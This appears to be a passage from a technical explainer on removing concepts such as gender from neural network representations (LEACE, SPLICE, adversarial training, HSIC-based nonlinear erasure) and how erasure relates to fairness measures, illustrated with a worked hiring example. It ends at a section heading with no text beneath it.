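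Linear erasure can remove a concept from real representations with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios biographies, after which logistic regression could recover it no better than chance. Erasure lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the gap in true-positive rates between genders from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

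### Adding a constraint for the task

LEACE uses no task labels. It keeps the edit small to try to preserve whatever else the representation contains, but if the task and concept are strongly correlated, even the smallest edit that erases the concept may remove much of the information that predicts the task.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters therefore added a second constraint. They called the method SPLICE, and the published version renames it SPLINCE. With Y for the task label, it solves

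minimise E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0 and Cov(PX, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

For centred data, SPLICE's solution is P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW. The columns of U span everything perpendicular to WΣ_XZ, the concept's whitened covariances. The columns of V span WΣ_XY, the task's whitened covariances, together with everything perpendicular to both WΣ_XZ and WΣ_XY. SPLICE whitens the representation, maps the concept's directions to zero, leaves the task's directions and everything unrelated to either unchanged, and then undoes the whitening.

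With a two-valued concept and task, this again means moving every example along a. Only u changes: SPLICE adjusts it so that the amount it subtracts has no covariance with the task label. For the applicants, u becomes (−0.6, 1). All three methods now leave each applicant with some multiple of q:

| Method | New representation | Covariance with suitability | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
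| No edit | (s, g) | (1, 0.6) | 0 |
| SAL or mean projection | (0.74q, −0.44q) | (0.47, −0.28) | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (q, 0) | (0.64, 0) | 1.36 |
| SPLICE | (1.56q, 0.94q) | (1, 0.6) | 2.13 |

SPLICE restores the covariance by scaling up what remains after erasure. If the correlation between s and g is ρ, erasure shrinks the covariance between q and suitability to 1 − ρ², and SPLICE multiplies what remains by 1/(1 − ρ²). This multiplier is 1.56 at κ = 0.8 and 2.78 at κ = 0.9, and it would magnify any noise in the representation along with the signal.

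SPLICE's two constraints can also contradict each other. If the representation is a single number that measures suitability, its covariance with gender and its covariance with the task lie along the same direction. No projection can both delete and keep that direction, so SPLICE has no solution.

### When the choice of projection makes no difference

A last layer trained on the output of SAL, LEACE or SPLICE would make the same predictions, even though the outputs look quite different in the table. The layer takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, and after each method that sum is a multiple of q. The layer can scale its weights to give q the same optimal weight after any of the three methods.

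Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved this in general. Let A and B be two projections with the same kernel. The difference between x and Bx lies in the kernel of B, because applying B twice has the same effect as applying it once. It therefore lies in the kernel of A too, which means Ax = ABx. A last layer with weights w that reads Ax computes

w · Ax = w · A(Bx) = (Aᵀw) · Bx

So a layer that reads Bx can produce exactly the same scores as a layer that reads Ax with weights w, by using the weights Aᵀw. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, so the two layers have the same set of possible predictions. If both minimise the same strictly convex loss, their predictions are identical, because such a loss has only one best set of predictions.

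SAL (with all its directions), LEACE and SPLICE all have the column space of Σ_XZ as their kernel, so the theorem covers them. Anyone who plans to refit the last layer without regularisation can choose the simplest of the three. SPLICE's extra constraint cannot preserve task information that LEACE loses, since both remove the same directions.

The choice of erasure method does matter if the last layer stays frozen, because its weights suit one version of the representation better than another. It also matters if training penalises large weights, a common form of regularisation. After SPLICE, q has a larger scale than after LEACE, so a layer can use it with smaller weights and incur a smaller penalty. Finally, the choice matters if the edit is made deep inside a network whose later layers are not retrained.

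Pont and Garth (2026) report results consistent with the theorem in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They applied several erasure methods to representations from networks that had not been trained on the target tasks, so a new task classifier had to learn from the edited representations. They used four datasets: Waterbirds, Bias in Bios, Dial-Mention (tweets) and Jigsaw (online comments). The table gives worst-group accuracy.

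| Dataset | Before erasure | LEACE | SPLICE | Separation, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.5% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 74.5% |
| Bias in Bios | 78.8% | 59.5% | 59.0% | 81.6% |
| Dial-Mention | 39.2% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 58.0% |
| Jigsaw | 53.3% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 60.6% |

LEACE and SPLICE gave the same result on three datasets and differed by half a point on Bias in Bios. On Waterbirds, where background and bird are strongly correlated, exact erasure lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 points, a loss of more than half, even though the method provably makes the smallest possible edit. On the tweets, where accuracy was already poor, erasure improved it.

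The last column shows a way around the theorem: changing the representation before erasure. Pont and Garth trained a transformation that reduces how much erasing the concept would harm task performance, then applied LEACE. This requires both task and concept labels and an extra round of training, so it loses some of the simplicity that made exact methods attractive.

### Where SPLICE does better

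Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, who introduced SPLICE, found that it outperformed other erasure methods in their experiments. On Bias in Bios, they varied how strongly gender was correlated with profession, and SPLICE's advantage in worst-group accuracy appeared as the correlation rose. At a correlation of 0.9, SPLICE kept all of the covariance with the task label, by construction, while LEACE kept 7% and SAL 0.1%. Their theorem implies that any advantage over LEACE or SAL must come from regularisation or from a layer that did not fully adapt, rather than from task information that only SPLICE preserves.

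The case for SPLICE is clearer in language models, because nobody refits their last layer after the edit. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* describes an attempt to remove gender stereotypes about professions from Meta's Llama 2 7B while keeping factual gender, as in a word like *waitress*. The experiment measured the factor by which each kind of gender information multiplies the odds of the matching pronoun, where a factor of 1 means no effect.

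| | Stereotype factor | Factual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.7 |
| SAL | about 0.8 | 5.9 |
| LEACE | about 0.8 | 12.1 |
| SPLICE | about 0.8 | 24.3 |

SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all removed the stereotype about equally well and reversed it slightly. SAL also removed much of the model's response to factual gender, and LEACE removed some of it. SPLICE strengthened that response by more than half. Keeping a covariance fixed at the point of the edit therefore does not keep the model's behaviour fixed, although here the error was in the more welcome direction.

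Belrose and colleagues had earlier found a large difference between SAL and LEACE when they removed part-of-speech information from every layer of a language model in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss at predicting text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The loss with SAL was higher than the 2.90 that would result from guessing from word frequencies alone. SAL did more harm than LEACE in all seven models they tested. Some of the difference may come from the constant term in LEACE, which keeps the average representation in place and which SAL lacks. Still, anyone who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much these models depend on parts of speech.

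### Giving up the guarantee to spare the task

Joint subspace estimation removes only directions perpendicular to the task directions, so any information about the concept that lies along the task directions stays in the representation.

For the applicants, this means deleting g and leaving the task feature s unchanged. A suited man and a suited woman then get the same score, as the causal definition requires. But a linear probe can still predict gender from s, so the representation is not guarded.

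Joint subspace estimation and LEACE have different kernels, so the equal-predictions theorem does not apply and refitting the last layer will not make the two methods equivalent. The correlation left by joint subspace estimation may do no harm if the concept is spurious, since the goal is a classifier that ignores the concept. But if the concept is sensitive, such as gender, a developer who has promised that it is linearly undetectable cannot use joint subspace estimation.

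### What the predictions can still reveal

Linear guardedness describes the representation, but users see the classifier's predictions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, if a linear probe cannot find gender in the representation, the predictions of a two-class linear classifier trained on it cannot reveal gender either. The paper also shows that this guarantee can fail completely with more than two classes.

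Guardedness only limits what linear probes can extract. Information about the concept may still be there, and a later processing step can put it into a form that a linear probe can use. This does not contradict the rule from information theory that processing data cannot add information to it, because the step only changes the form of information that was already there.

With two classes, a linear classifier computes a score and predicts one class if the score is above a threshold. Someone trying to guess gender from that prediction can only guess one gender above the threshold and the other below it, or make the same guess for everyone. Either way, the combined rule is itself a linear score with a threshold, so a thresholded linear probe could guess gender equally well from the representation directly. If the representation leaks at most some small amount ε to such probes, the predictions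 also leak at most ε.

The theorem assumes that task and concept each have two values and that the probes are "discretised", meaning that they output one probability on each side of a threshold. Ordinary probes output a range of probabilities, and guarding against them is not enough for the theorem to apply. For example, the number q has the same average for men and women, so it satisfies LEACE's condition. But a classifier that accepts everyone with a positive q accepts 400 men and 100 women, and anyone who sees its decisions can guess gender with 80% accuracy. The bound does not apply because a thresholded probe on q could already predict gender with 80% accuracy. Equal averages therefore do not establish that a binary classifier's decisions are free of the concept, which also matters for measures of fairness.

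With more than two classes, the argument breaks down even for the strictest linear probes. Take four equally large clusters of people, one in each quadrant of a plane:

| Quadrant | Position | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | Woman |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | Man |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | Woman |
| 4 | (1, −1) | Man |

The average position is (0, 0) for both genders, so by the equivalence above, a linear probe trained on a convex loss learns nothing about gender. A classifier with four classes, perhaps four professions, can still give each class a weight vector that points into its own quadrant, such as α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α is positive. A person at (1, 1) then gets scores of 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the classifier predicts class 1. A softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities, gives class 1 a probability of 78% at α = 1 and more than 99.9% at α = 5.

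The predicted class now identifies the quadrant and therefore the gender, since classes 1 and 3 are women and classes 2 and 4 are men. A linear probe can recover gender from the predicted class by giving two classes a positive weight and the other two a negative weight. Each of the four scores is a linear function of the position and reveals nothing about gender by itself. Gender leaks when the classifier picks the largest score, because that operation is not linear.

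Ravfogel and colleagues extended the construction to any data that linear boundaries can divide into single-gender regions. A classifier with one class per region can then reveal gender completely, no matter how well the representation is guarded against linear probes.

They tested both results on BERT representations of the Bias in Bios biographies, using R-LACE to guard gender. Linear probes then predicted gender at most two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. For the two-class case, they sampled 15 pairs of professions and compared ordinary profession classifiers with classifiers trained specifically to reveal gender. The specially trained classifiers leaked some information about gender because R-LACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies, but the ordinary ones leaked much less.

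The multiclass experiments used classifiers trained with 2 to 64 outputs. With 4 to 8 outputs, the predicted labels were enough to recover gender almost perfectly.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained these multiclass classifiers to leak gender, not to predict professions. They trained each one together with a second model that guessed gender from its output, so the labels could mean whatever made that guess easiest. The experiment shows that gender was still in the guarded representations and that one softmax layer is enough to expose it. It does not measure how much an ordinary classifier for 28 occupations would leak, since such a classifier would be trained to sort people by gender only as far as that helped predict their jobs. The low leakage that Ravfogel and colleagues found in practice was for ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions.

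## Can every trace of a concept be removed, and at what cost?

Even when linear probes cannot predict a concept from a representation, more flexible probes may still be able to. Two groups of methods are meant to prevent this. Adversarial training is used to remove the concept while the encoder is being trained. Nonlinear erasure edits a finished representation, with the aim that no probe can predict the concept better than guessing from its base rate.

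### Training an encoder against a probe

In adversarial training, an encoder, a task classifier and a probe all learn at the same time. The probe predicts the concept from the representation and minimises its own loss. The encoder and the task classifier minimise

task loss − λ × probe loss

where λ sets how much defeating the probe counts. The encoder therefore does best when the representation makes the task easy and the concept hard to predict.

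Developers usually implement adversarial training with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. The layer passes the representation to the probe unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient that flows back from the probe's loss to the encoder. The probe therefore learns to predict the concept while the encoder learns to make that prediction harder. Because the encoder is still being trained, it could in principle stop computing the concept altogether, which INLP and LEACE cannot achieve because they only edit the encoder's output.

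In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. New probes trained afterward on the encoder's output could still recover demographic traits of the tweets' writers. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that defeating the adversary during training does not guarantee that a later probe will fail. During training, the encoder only has to defeat one probe, which is still being trained too.

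Kumar and colleagues identified a different problem, which would remain even if the adversary were the best possible probe. Their Theorem 3.3 shows that a probe can have exactly the same accuracy on two encoders even when only one is free of the concept.

A small change to the applicant example illustrates this. Suppose an early, frozen part of the encoder produces a suitability score m and a gender score g. The 200 applicants who break the usual link between gender and suitability have unusually clear applications, so their suitability scores are 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1. A trainable layer then combines m and g into one number, and the classifier uses its sign to predict who is suited. A clean encoder outputs m, while a tilted one outputs 0.8m + 0.6g.

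| Group | Applicants | (m, g) | Clean encoder | Tilted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited men | 400 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Unsuited women | 400 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.4 |
| Suited women | 100 | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Unsuited men | 100 | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.8 |

Both encoders classify every applicant correctly. With either encoder, a linear probe given only the output can identify gender for at most 80% of applicants, by guessing "man" above zero and "woman" below it. Yet the tilted encoder depends heavily on gender. Changing a suited man's gender score would lower its output from 1.4 to 0.2, while the clean encoder's output would stay at 1.

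The tilted encoder also has a larger margin on the main task, 1.4 instead of 1, for the same reason that tilting enlarged the probe's margin in Lemma 3.1. The first part of the theorem guarantees that such an encoder exists whenever the concept features also separate the task labels of the examples closest to the boundary. The second part shows that, under further assumptions about those examples, the tilted encoder also has a lower combined adversarial loss, so training would move away from the clean encoder.

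The second part is less robust because its proof uses a max-margin loss. With the usual logistic loss, the tilt lowers the task loss from 0.26 to 0.21, but it lowers the probe's loss by more, from 0.69 to 0.56. The clean encoder therefore has the lower combined loss at λ = 1, and the tilted encoder has the lower one only when λ is below about 0.4. The theorem shows that adversarial training can go wrong even with a perfectly good probe, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in practice.

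### What adversarial training did in practice

Kumar and colleagues compared adversarial training with standard training on the four datasets they had used for INLP. They trained the encoder, the task classifier and the probe together, rather than keeping the features frozen as the theorem assumes. They tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2 and reported the one that removed the concept best.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction, but the score stayed well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score. No value of λ reduced the score to zero on any of these real datasets. On the synthetic sentences, the score was zero with standard training but above zero with adversarial training.

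Another experiment started with clean classifiers, trained on data in which the task and the concept were uncorrelated, and then switched to adversarial training on correlated data. The spuriousness score rose after the switch on both MultiNLI and the synthetic sentences, so the adversary failed to protect a clean classifier from a shortcut in the new data. This experiment alone does not show that the adversary caused the damage, since standard training on the new data would also have pushed a classifier toward the shortcut. The comparison on the synthetic sentences is better evidence that adversarial training itself did harm.

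When every synthetic label was correct, adversarial training left no measurable reliance on sentence length. The failures appeared after 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the reliance on length, so some of the failure may come from overfitting.

The MultiNLI results also show why a probe is a poor guide to whether removal is complete. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy leveled off above 50%, at a value that rose with κ. This would happen even if the encoder kept no trace of the concept, because the task features alone help to predict it.

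In the applicant example, a developer who sees probe accuracy stop at 80% cannot tell whether the encoder represents only the task or still mixes in the concept. Raising λ to push probe accuracy lower will start to reduce task accuracy. When the task and concept are correlated, 50% probe accuracy is never a reasonable target for a useful classifier.

### Why a kernel stops only some probes

Nonlinear erasure is meant to reduce any classifier's accuracy at predicting the concept to 50%, or whatever the base rate is. An early approach, used in the kernel versions of R-LACE and SAL, was to apply linear erasure after a nonlinear step. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Using one amounts to expanding each representation into a longer list of features, such as products of its original numbers, and linear erasure is then performed on those features.

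Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that protecting expanded features against linear probes is not enough, because a probe can apply a further nonlinear step of its own.

In the four-quadrant example from the previous section, neither coordinate has any covariance with gender, but their product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Suppose a kernel method expands each position (x, y) into (x, y, xy). Linear erasure then deletes the third feature because it predicts gender, which leaves (x, y, 0). A probe that multiplies the first two features can still recover gender perfectly.

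Linear erasure among the expanded features would guarantee full protection only if those features were approximately Gaussian, because zero covariance implies independence in a Gaussian distribution. The features of a real network need not be approximately Gaussian.

### Measuring every kind of dependence

Complete protection requires a representation that is statistically independent of the concept, meaning that its whole distribution, not just its average, is the same for every concept value. Akbari and colleagues measure dependence on the concept with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

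Covariance detects only straight-line relationships. HSIC generalises it by considering smooth nonlinear functions of the representation and of the concept, and adding up the squares of the independent ways in which such functions vary together. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one, it is zero exactly when the representation and the concept are independent. For n examples, the estimate is

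HSIC ≈ trace(K J L J) / n²

where K lists how similar each pair of examples is in the representation, L lists how similar their concept values are, and J is a matrix that subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when people with similar representations tend to share the same concept value.

In the four-quadrant example, HSIC with a linear kernel is zero because men and women have the same average position. With a Gaussian kernel, which assigns exp(−d²/4) to two people at distance d, HSIC is about 0.05, which reveals the dependence between position and gender. If we keep only the vertical coordinate, half of the women and half of the men are at the top, and HSIC falls to zero.

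Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues introduce, trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between its output and the concept. It must also stop the encoder from discarding everything else, so it rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original representation, and between the output and the task label if one is available. These goals conflict, and optimising them all at once is likely to end in a poor compromise. Obliviator therefore works in rounds of two steps:

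1. Train an encoder that reduces dependence on the concept a little while keeping the output dependent on the original representation, the previous round's representation and, optionally, the task label.
2. Find functions of the new output that vary most strongly with the information worth keeping but have no correlation with the concept, and pass them to the next round.

The second step makes useful information that has become faint easier for the next encoder to find. Including the original representation helps even when the task label is available. HSIC adds many kinds of dependence into one total, so an encoder can lose the weaker kinds with little penalty, and some kinds that are weak between the encoder's output and the label are stronger between its output and the original representation. The rounds also produce a series of intermediate representations, so developers can see how much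 task accuracy they lose with each further reduction in the concept.

Simai and colleagues still use HSIC to remove the concept, but question using it to preserve other information. Shrinking a representation towards zero lowers its HSIC with the original, even though the shrinking is reversible and loses no information. HSIC is therefore a poor measure of how much information remains.

Their method uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The encoder e turns the representation x into a code. The decoder d receives the code and, separately, the concept value c, and tries to restore x. Training minimises

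‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)

averaged over the examples. Since the decoder already has the concept, the code does not need to contain it. But the code has to contain everything else, or the decoder could not restore x. The HSIC term then pushes out whatever traces of the concept are left. The method uses no task labels and has no adversary. Even its longest training runs took less time than 15 rounds of Obliviator.

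### What near-complete erasure costs

Simai and colleagues tested their method on BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios biographies. Their gender probe was a neural network with five hidden layers. They trained it three times on each edited representation and kept the most accurate result. The table compares methods at roughly the same level of gender leakage.

| BERT representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
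|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | At least 99.4% | 80.5% |
| Autoencoder | About 56% | About 74% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | About 56% | About 61% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | About 56% | About 56% |

Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time, so all three edits removed nearly everything the probe could find. The autoencoder lowered profession accuracy by between 6 and 7 points, while the two versions of Obliviator lowered it by about 20 and 25. When Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same dataset, it lowered accuracy by two points but protected gender only against linear probes.

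The other methods in the comparison either lost much more accuracy in predicting profession or leaked much more information about gender. They included LEOPARD, a 2025 method by Saillenfest and Lemberger that is designed to match the distributions of the two groups directly.

Removing the last traces of gender also lowered profession accuracy. After 200 passes through the training data, the autoencoder's gender accuracy was 60.4% and its profession accuracy was 76.3%. After another 300 passes, gender accuracy had fallen by 5.7 points to 54.7%, and profession accuracy by 4 points to 72.3%.

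The loss in profession accuracy also depended on the language model. With DeepSeek's representations, profession accuracy fell from 84.8% to 76.3% when the gender probe's accuracy was about 57%. With LLaMA's, it fell only from 83.4% to about 81%, but gender was less well hidden, as the probe was still right about 63% of the time.

These figures come from the best of five runs, chosen by the trade-off between the two accuracies, so a single run would probably do somewhat worse. The low gender accuracy does not seem to depend on one kind of probe, since three other kinds reached between 54.3% and 56.8% on the BERT biographies. Protection was weaker on tweets where the concept was race, as estimated from dialect, and the main task was to detect whether the author mentions another user. A probe that looks up the most similar examples reached 57.3% on these tweets, against a base rate of 50.1%.

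Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly on the tweets, comparing HSIC on fresh data with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the race labels. Before erasure, samples of 1,000 tweets were always enough to detect dependence. After erasure, samples of that size never were, but 13 out of 20 samples of 5,000 tweets still revealed it, so race had become much harder to detect but had not been completely removed.

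### The most that perfect erasure can keep

A better algorithm might erase a concept while losing less of the other information, but only up to a limit. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) derived how much information can be kept when every trace of the concept is removed.

They measure information in terms of entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify something. Let R be the original representation, R′ the edited one and C the concept. H(R | C) is the entropy of the representation for someone who already knows the concept, and I(R′; R) is the information that the edited representation retains about the original. For any edit that removes the concept completely,

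I(R′; R) ≤ H(R | C)

The proof starts from an identity:

I(R′; R) = I(R′; C) + I(R′; R | C) − I(R′; C | R)

The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the edit uses only R, so R′ cannot contain any information about the concept that R lacks. The middle term is the information R′ gives about R once the concept is known, and it cannot exceed H(R | C), the uncertainty about R that remains given the concept.

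In the earlier four-quadrant example, each quadrant contains a quarter of the people. Identifying a person's quadrant takes two yes-or-no questions, so the representation holds 2 bits. Once we know someone's gender, only two quadrants are possible, so H(R | C) is 1 bit. Perfect erasure can keep at most that 1 bit, and keeping only the vertical coordinate achieves this. An edit that keeps more than H(R | C) leaks at least the excess about the concept, so an edit that keeps both bits must leak 1 bit, which fully reveals gender.

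The effect of erasure on accuracy depends on the task. Keeping only the vertical coordinate doesn't reduce accuracy if the task is to tell the top half from the bottom half. If each quadrant stands for a different profession, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the classifier has to guess between two professions at each height. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate would also remove gender and retain 1 bit, but it would be useless for telling top from bottom. The limit applies to the amount of information retained, regardless of whether the task needs that information.

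The applicants show how far apart quantity and usefulness can be. Suppose the representation records each applicant's suitability and gender exactly. Among people of the same gender, 80% fall on one side of the suitability line and 20% on the other, so H(R | C) is 0.72 bits. The following code reaches that limit:

| Code | Applicants with this code | Share of all men | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|---|
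| A | 400 suited men and 400 unsuited women | 80% | 80% |
| B | 100 unsuited men and 100 suited women | 20% | 20% |

The code contains no information about gender, because men and women receive each letter equally often. It keeps as much information about the original representation as any perfect erasure can. But exactly half of the applicants with each letter are suited to the job, so the code does not help in deciding whom to hire.

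Other codes keep less information overall and more of what the employer needs, but their accuracy is still limited. If the representation is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must accept men and women at the same rate. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women are suited, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 60 percentage points. With equal numbers of men and women, the average error is at least 30%, so no such classifier can exceed 70% accuracy.

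After LEACE, by contrast, the sign of the remaining number still identified every suited applicant. Any algorithm that removes the gender information LEACE leaves behind loses at least 30 points here.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used their analysis to develop a method called the perfect erasure function. It gives people from different groups the same code if their representations are equally common within their own groups, as codes A and B do. A mapping without randomness can reach the limit only if the groups' distributions have the same set of probabilities, though these may belong to different representations. For other data, they use a randomised mapping that still removes the concept but keeps less of the other information.

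On synthetic data with a known distribution, the method removed the concept completely and reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the concept, while two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept but lost most of the other information. On real embeddings of words and texts, which required estimating the distributions from a finite sample, the method still leaked less than the others and kept about as much information as FaRM and KRaM.

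### When the concept is tied to what is worth keeping

The guarantees for the autoencoder depend on an assumption that does not hold for the applicants. Simai and colleagues assume that some process combines the concept C with everything else, U, to produce the representation. They also assume that no two combinations produce the same representation and that U and C are independent. They prove that if the decoder restores every representation perfectly and the code is independent of C, the code keeps all the information in U. That amount equals H(R | C), so such a code reaches the same limit.

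The proof needs independence because, as discussed in the first section, no method can erase a concept completely and also keep all the information entangled with it, such as the applicants' suitability. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an ideal solution that training on a finite sample may not reach. A separate result is that a small reconstruction error means the code has lost little of U, as long as small changes in the representation correspond to small changes in U.

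Even when an independent U exists, it may not be the information anyone wanted to keep. For the applicants, codes A and B are independent of gender, and together with gender they determine suitability exactly. A decoder can restore a suited man from "A" and "man", and an unsuited woman from "A" and "woman". The codes therefore satisfy both conditions of the theorem, even though they carry no information about suitability on their own.

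This also affects the autoencoder's second use, converting a representation from one concept value to another by giving the decoder a different value. In this example, changing "man" to "woman" would turn a man in a suit into a woman without one. Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, many with little connection to gender, which helps explain why profession accuracy held up so much better on the biographies.

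To find out what happens as independence gradually breaks down, Simai and colleagues ran a simulation. Each example had three independent hidden numbers, U₀, U₁ and U₂, and a concept with four equally common values. They determined the concept value by sorting the examples into quarters according to

αU₀ + √(1 − α²) × noise

At α = 0, the concept was unrelated to the hidden numbers, and at α = 1, it was the quarter of the distribution in which U₀ fell. A fixed random network turned the hidden numbers and the concept into a representation of 16 numbers. For each of nine values of α, the team trained a new autoencoder on 6,000 examples and tested it on 2,000 more.

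At every value of α, a nonlinear probe predicted the concept at only about the chance level of 25%. U₁ and U₂, which had no connection to the concept, remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code. The loss was confined to U₀. Most of it survived while α was at or below 0.5, and it became steadily harder to recover as α rose. When the assumption failed, erasure still removed the concept, but it also removed more of the information that overlapped with it.

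How much this gradual decline matters depends on which variables the task uses. If it used only U₁ and U₂, even α = 1 would do no harm. If the task were to decide whether U₀ is above its average, then at α = 1 the concept alone would determine the answer, and no representation independent of the concept could do better than chance.

The simulation also showed that a classifier used to check the results can miss errors. When the team converted examples to a different concept value, a classifier classified every conversion as successful at every α. Because the team had generated the data, they could also calculate what each converted example should have looked like. The average squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1, an increase the classifier did not detect. Even the larger error was far below the error of about 1.5 from leaving the examples unchanged.

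## Does removing a concept make decisions fair?

Erasure changes the representation a classifier uses, but fairness concerns the classifier's decisions. Probes test whether the concept is still recoverable from the representation, and counting acceptances in each group shows whether decisions differ between groups. Neither method shows whether a difference is unfair, because that depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the labels are right.

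### What independence guarantees

Complete erasure guarantees demographic parity, because any rule that uses only the erased representation must accept men and women at the same rate.

Removing a concept does not guarantee equal true-positive rates, which compare only suited men with suited women. For example, code A from the previous section goes to equal shares of men and women, but only to suited men and unsuited women. An employer who accepts everyone with code A has a parity gap of 0, but accepts every suited man and no suited woman, so the true-positive-rate gap is 1, the largest possible.

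The table compares this rule with a perfect classifier and with rules that accept the best applicants from each group.

| Rule | Men accepted | Women accepted | Suited men accepted | Suited women accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best 20% of each group | 20% | 20% | 25% | 100% | 70% |
| Best 50% of each group | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 100% | 70% |
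| Best 80% of each group | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Everyone with code A | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The previous section showed that no rule with parity can be more than 70% accurate here. Accuracy stays the same as the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 80%, because each increase adds equal numbers of suited men and unsuited women.

If 100 of 500 women and 400 of 500 men are suited to a job, an employer who accepts half of each group takes all 100 suited women, 150 unsuited women and only 250 of the suited men. A representation without gender can support this rule, but only if the encoder treats equally suited men and women differently.

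Taking 80% of each group equalises the true-positive rates, but it accepts 75% of the unsuited women and none of the unsuited men.

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that past managers wrongly marked 300 suited women as unsuited. The "perfect" classifier then turns away three-quarters of the suited women. If the 80% rule selects those 300 women, all its decisions are right, although its measured accuracy is still 70%. The recorded data look the same whether or not the labels are correct, so an employer can't find out which is true from any fairness measure calculated from those data.

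### Measures that conflict

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, use three general definitions of fairness:

- Independence: predictions have the same distribution in every group. Demographic parity is this condition applied to acceptances.
- Separation: predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label. This covers both true-positive and false-positive rates.
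- Sufficiency: people who receive the same prediction are equally likely to merit it, whatever their group.

Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of suited applicants and 10% of unsuited ones, regardless of gender. It satisfies separation but fails independence, since it accepts 74% of the men and 26% of the women. It also fails sufficiency, because 97% of the men it accepts are suited, compared with 69% of the women it accepts.

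The conflict between independence and separation follows from how acceptance rates add up. If a share p of a group is suited, the group's acceptance rate is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When both rates are the same for men and women, the parity gap is

(TPR − FPR) × (p for men − p for women)

which is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in this example. It can be zero only if equal shares of men and women are suited, or if the classifier accepts suited and unsuited people at the same rate, which makes it useless. A developer who erases gender completely has therefore chosen parity over separation, perhaps without meaning to.

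### How a weak probe limits the parity gap

Few methods achieve complete independence, so it helps to know how large the parity gap can be when a trace of the concept remains. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a bound for tasks with two classes and concept groups of equal size. If no linear probe can guess the concept with an accuracy more than ε above 50%, the parity gap of any linear classifier is at most 2ε. (They write the bound as 4ε because their measure counts the gap in acceptances and the equal gap in rejections.)

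To see why, suppose we guess "man" for everyone the classifier accepts and "woman" for everyone it rejects. If it accepts a share a of the men and b of the women, the guess is right for a share (a + 1 − b)/2 of all applicants, which is 50% plus half the parity gap. Because the classifier is linear, this way of guessing is a linear probe, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50% by more than ε. If the best linear probe is 52% accurate, the parity gap is at most 4 percentage points, however strongly gender is correlated with suitability.

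The bound requires a limit on the probe's accuracy, but LEACE limits only its loss. A probe that always gives the correct gender a probability of 50.1% has almost the same loss as a coin toss, yet it is never wrong. After LEACE, the classifier that accepts everyone with a positive q still has a parity gap of 0.60.

A probe's accuracy can also fail to reveal a gap in acceptance rates when the groups differ in size. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and a classifier accepts 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Guessing that accepted applicants are men and rejected applicants are women is right for 720 men and 80 women, or 80% of applicants. Always guessing "man" is right for 90%. The decisions therefore don't raise the probe's accuracy above the base rate, even though the acceptance rates differ by 0.60.

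### What erasure did to fairness gaps

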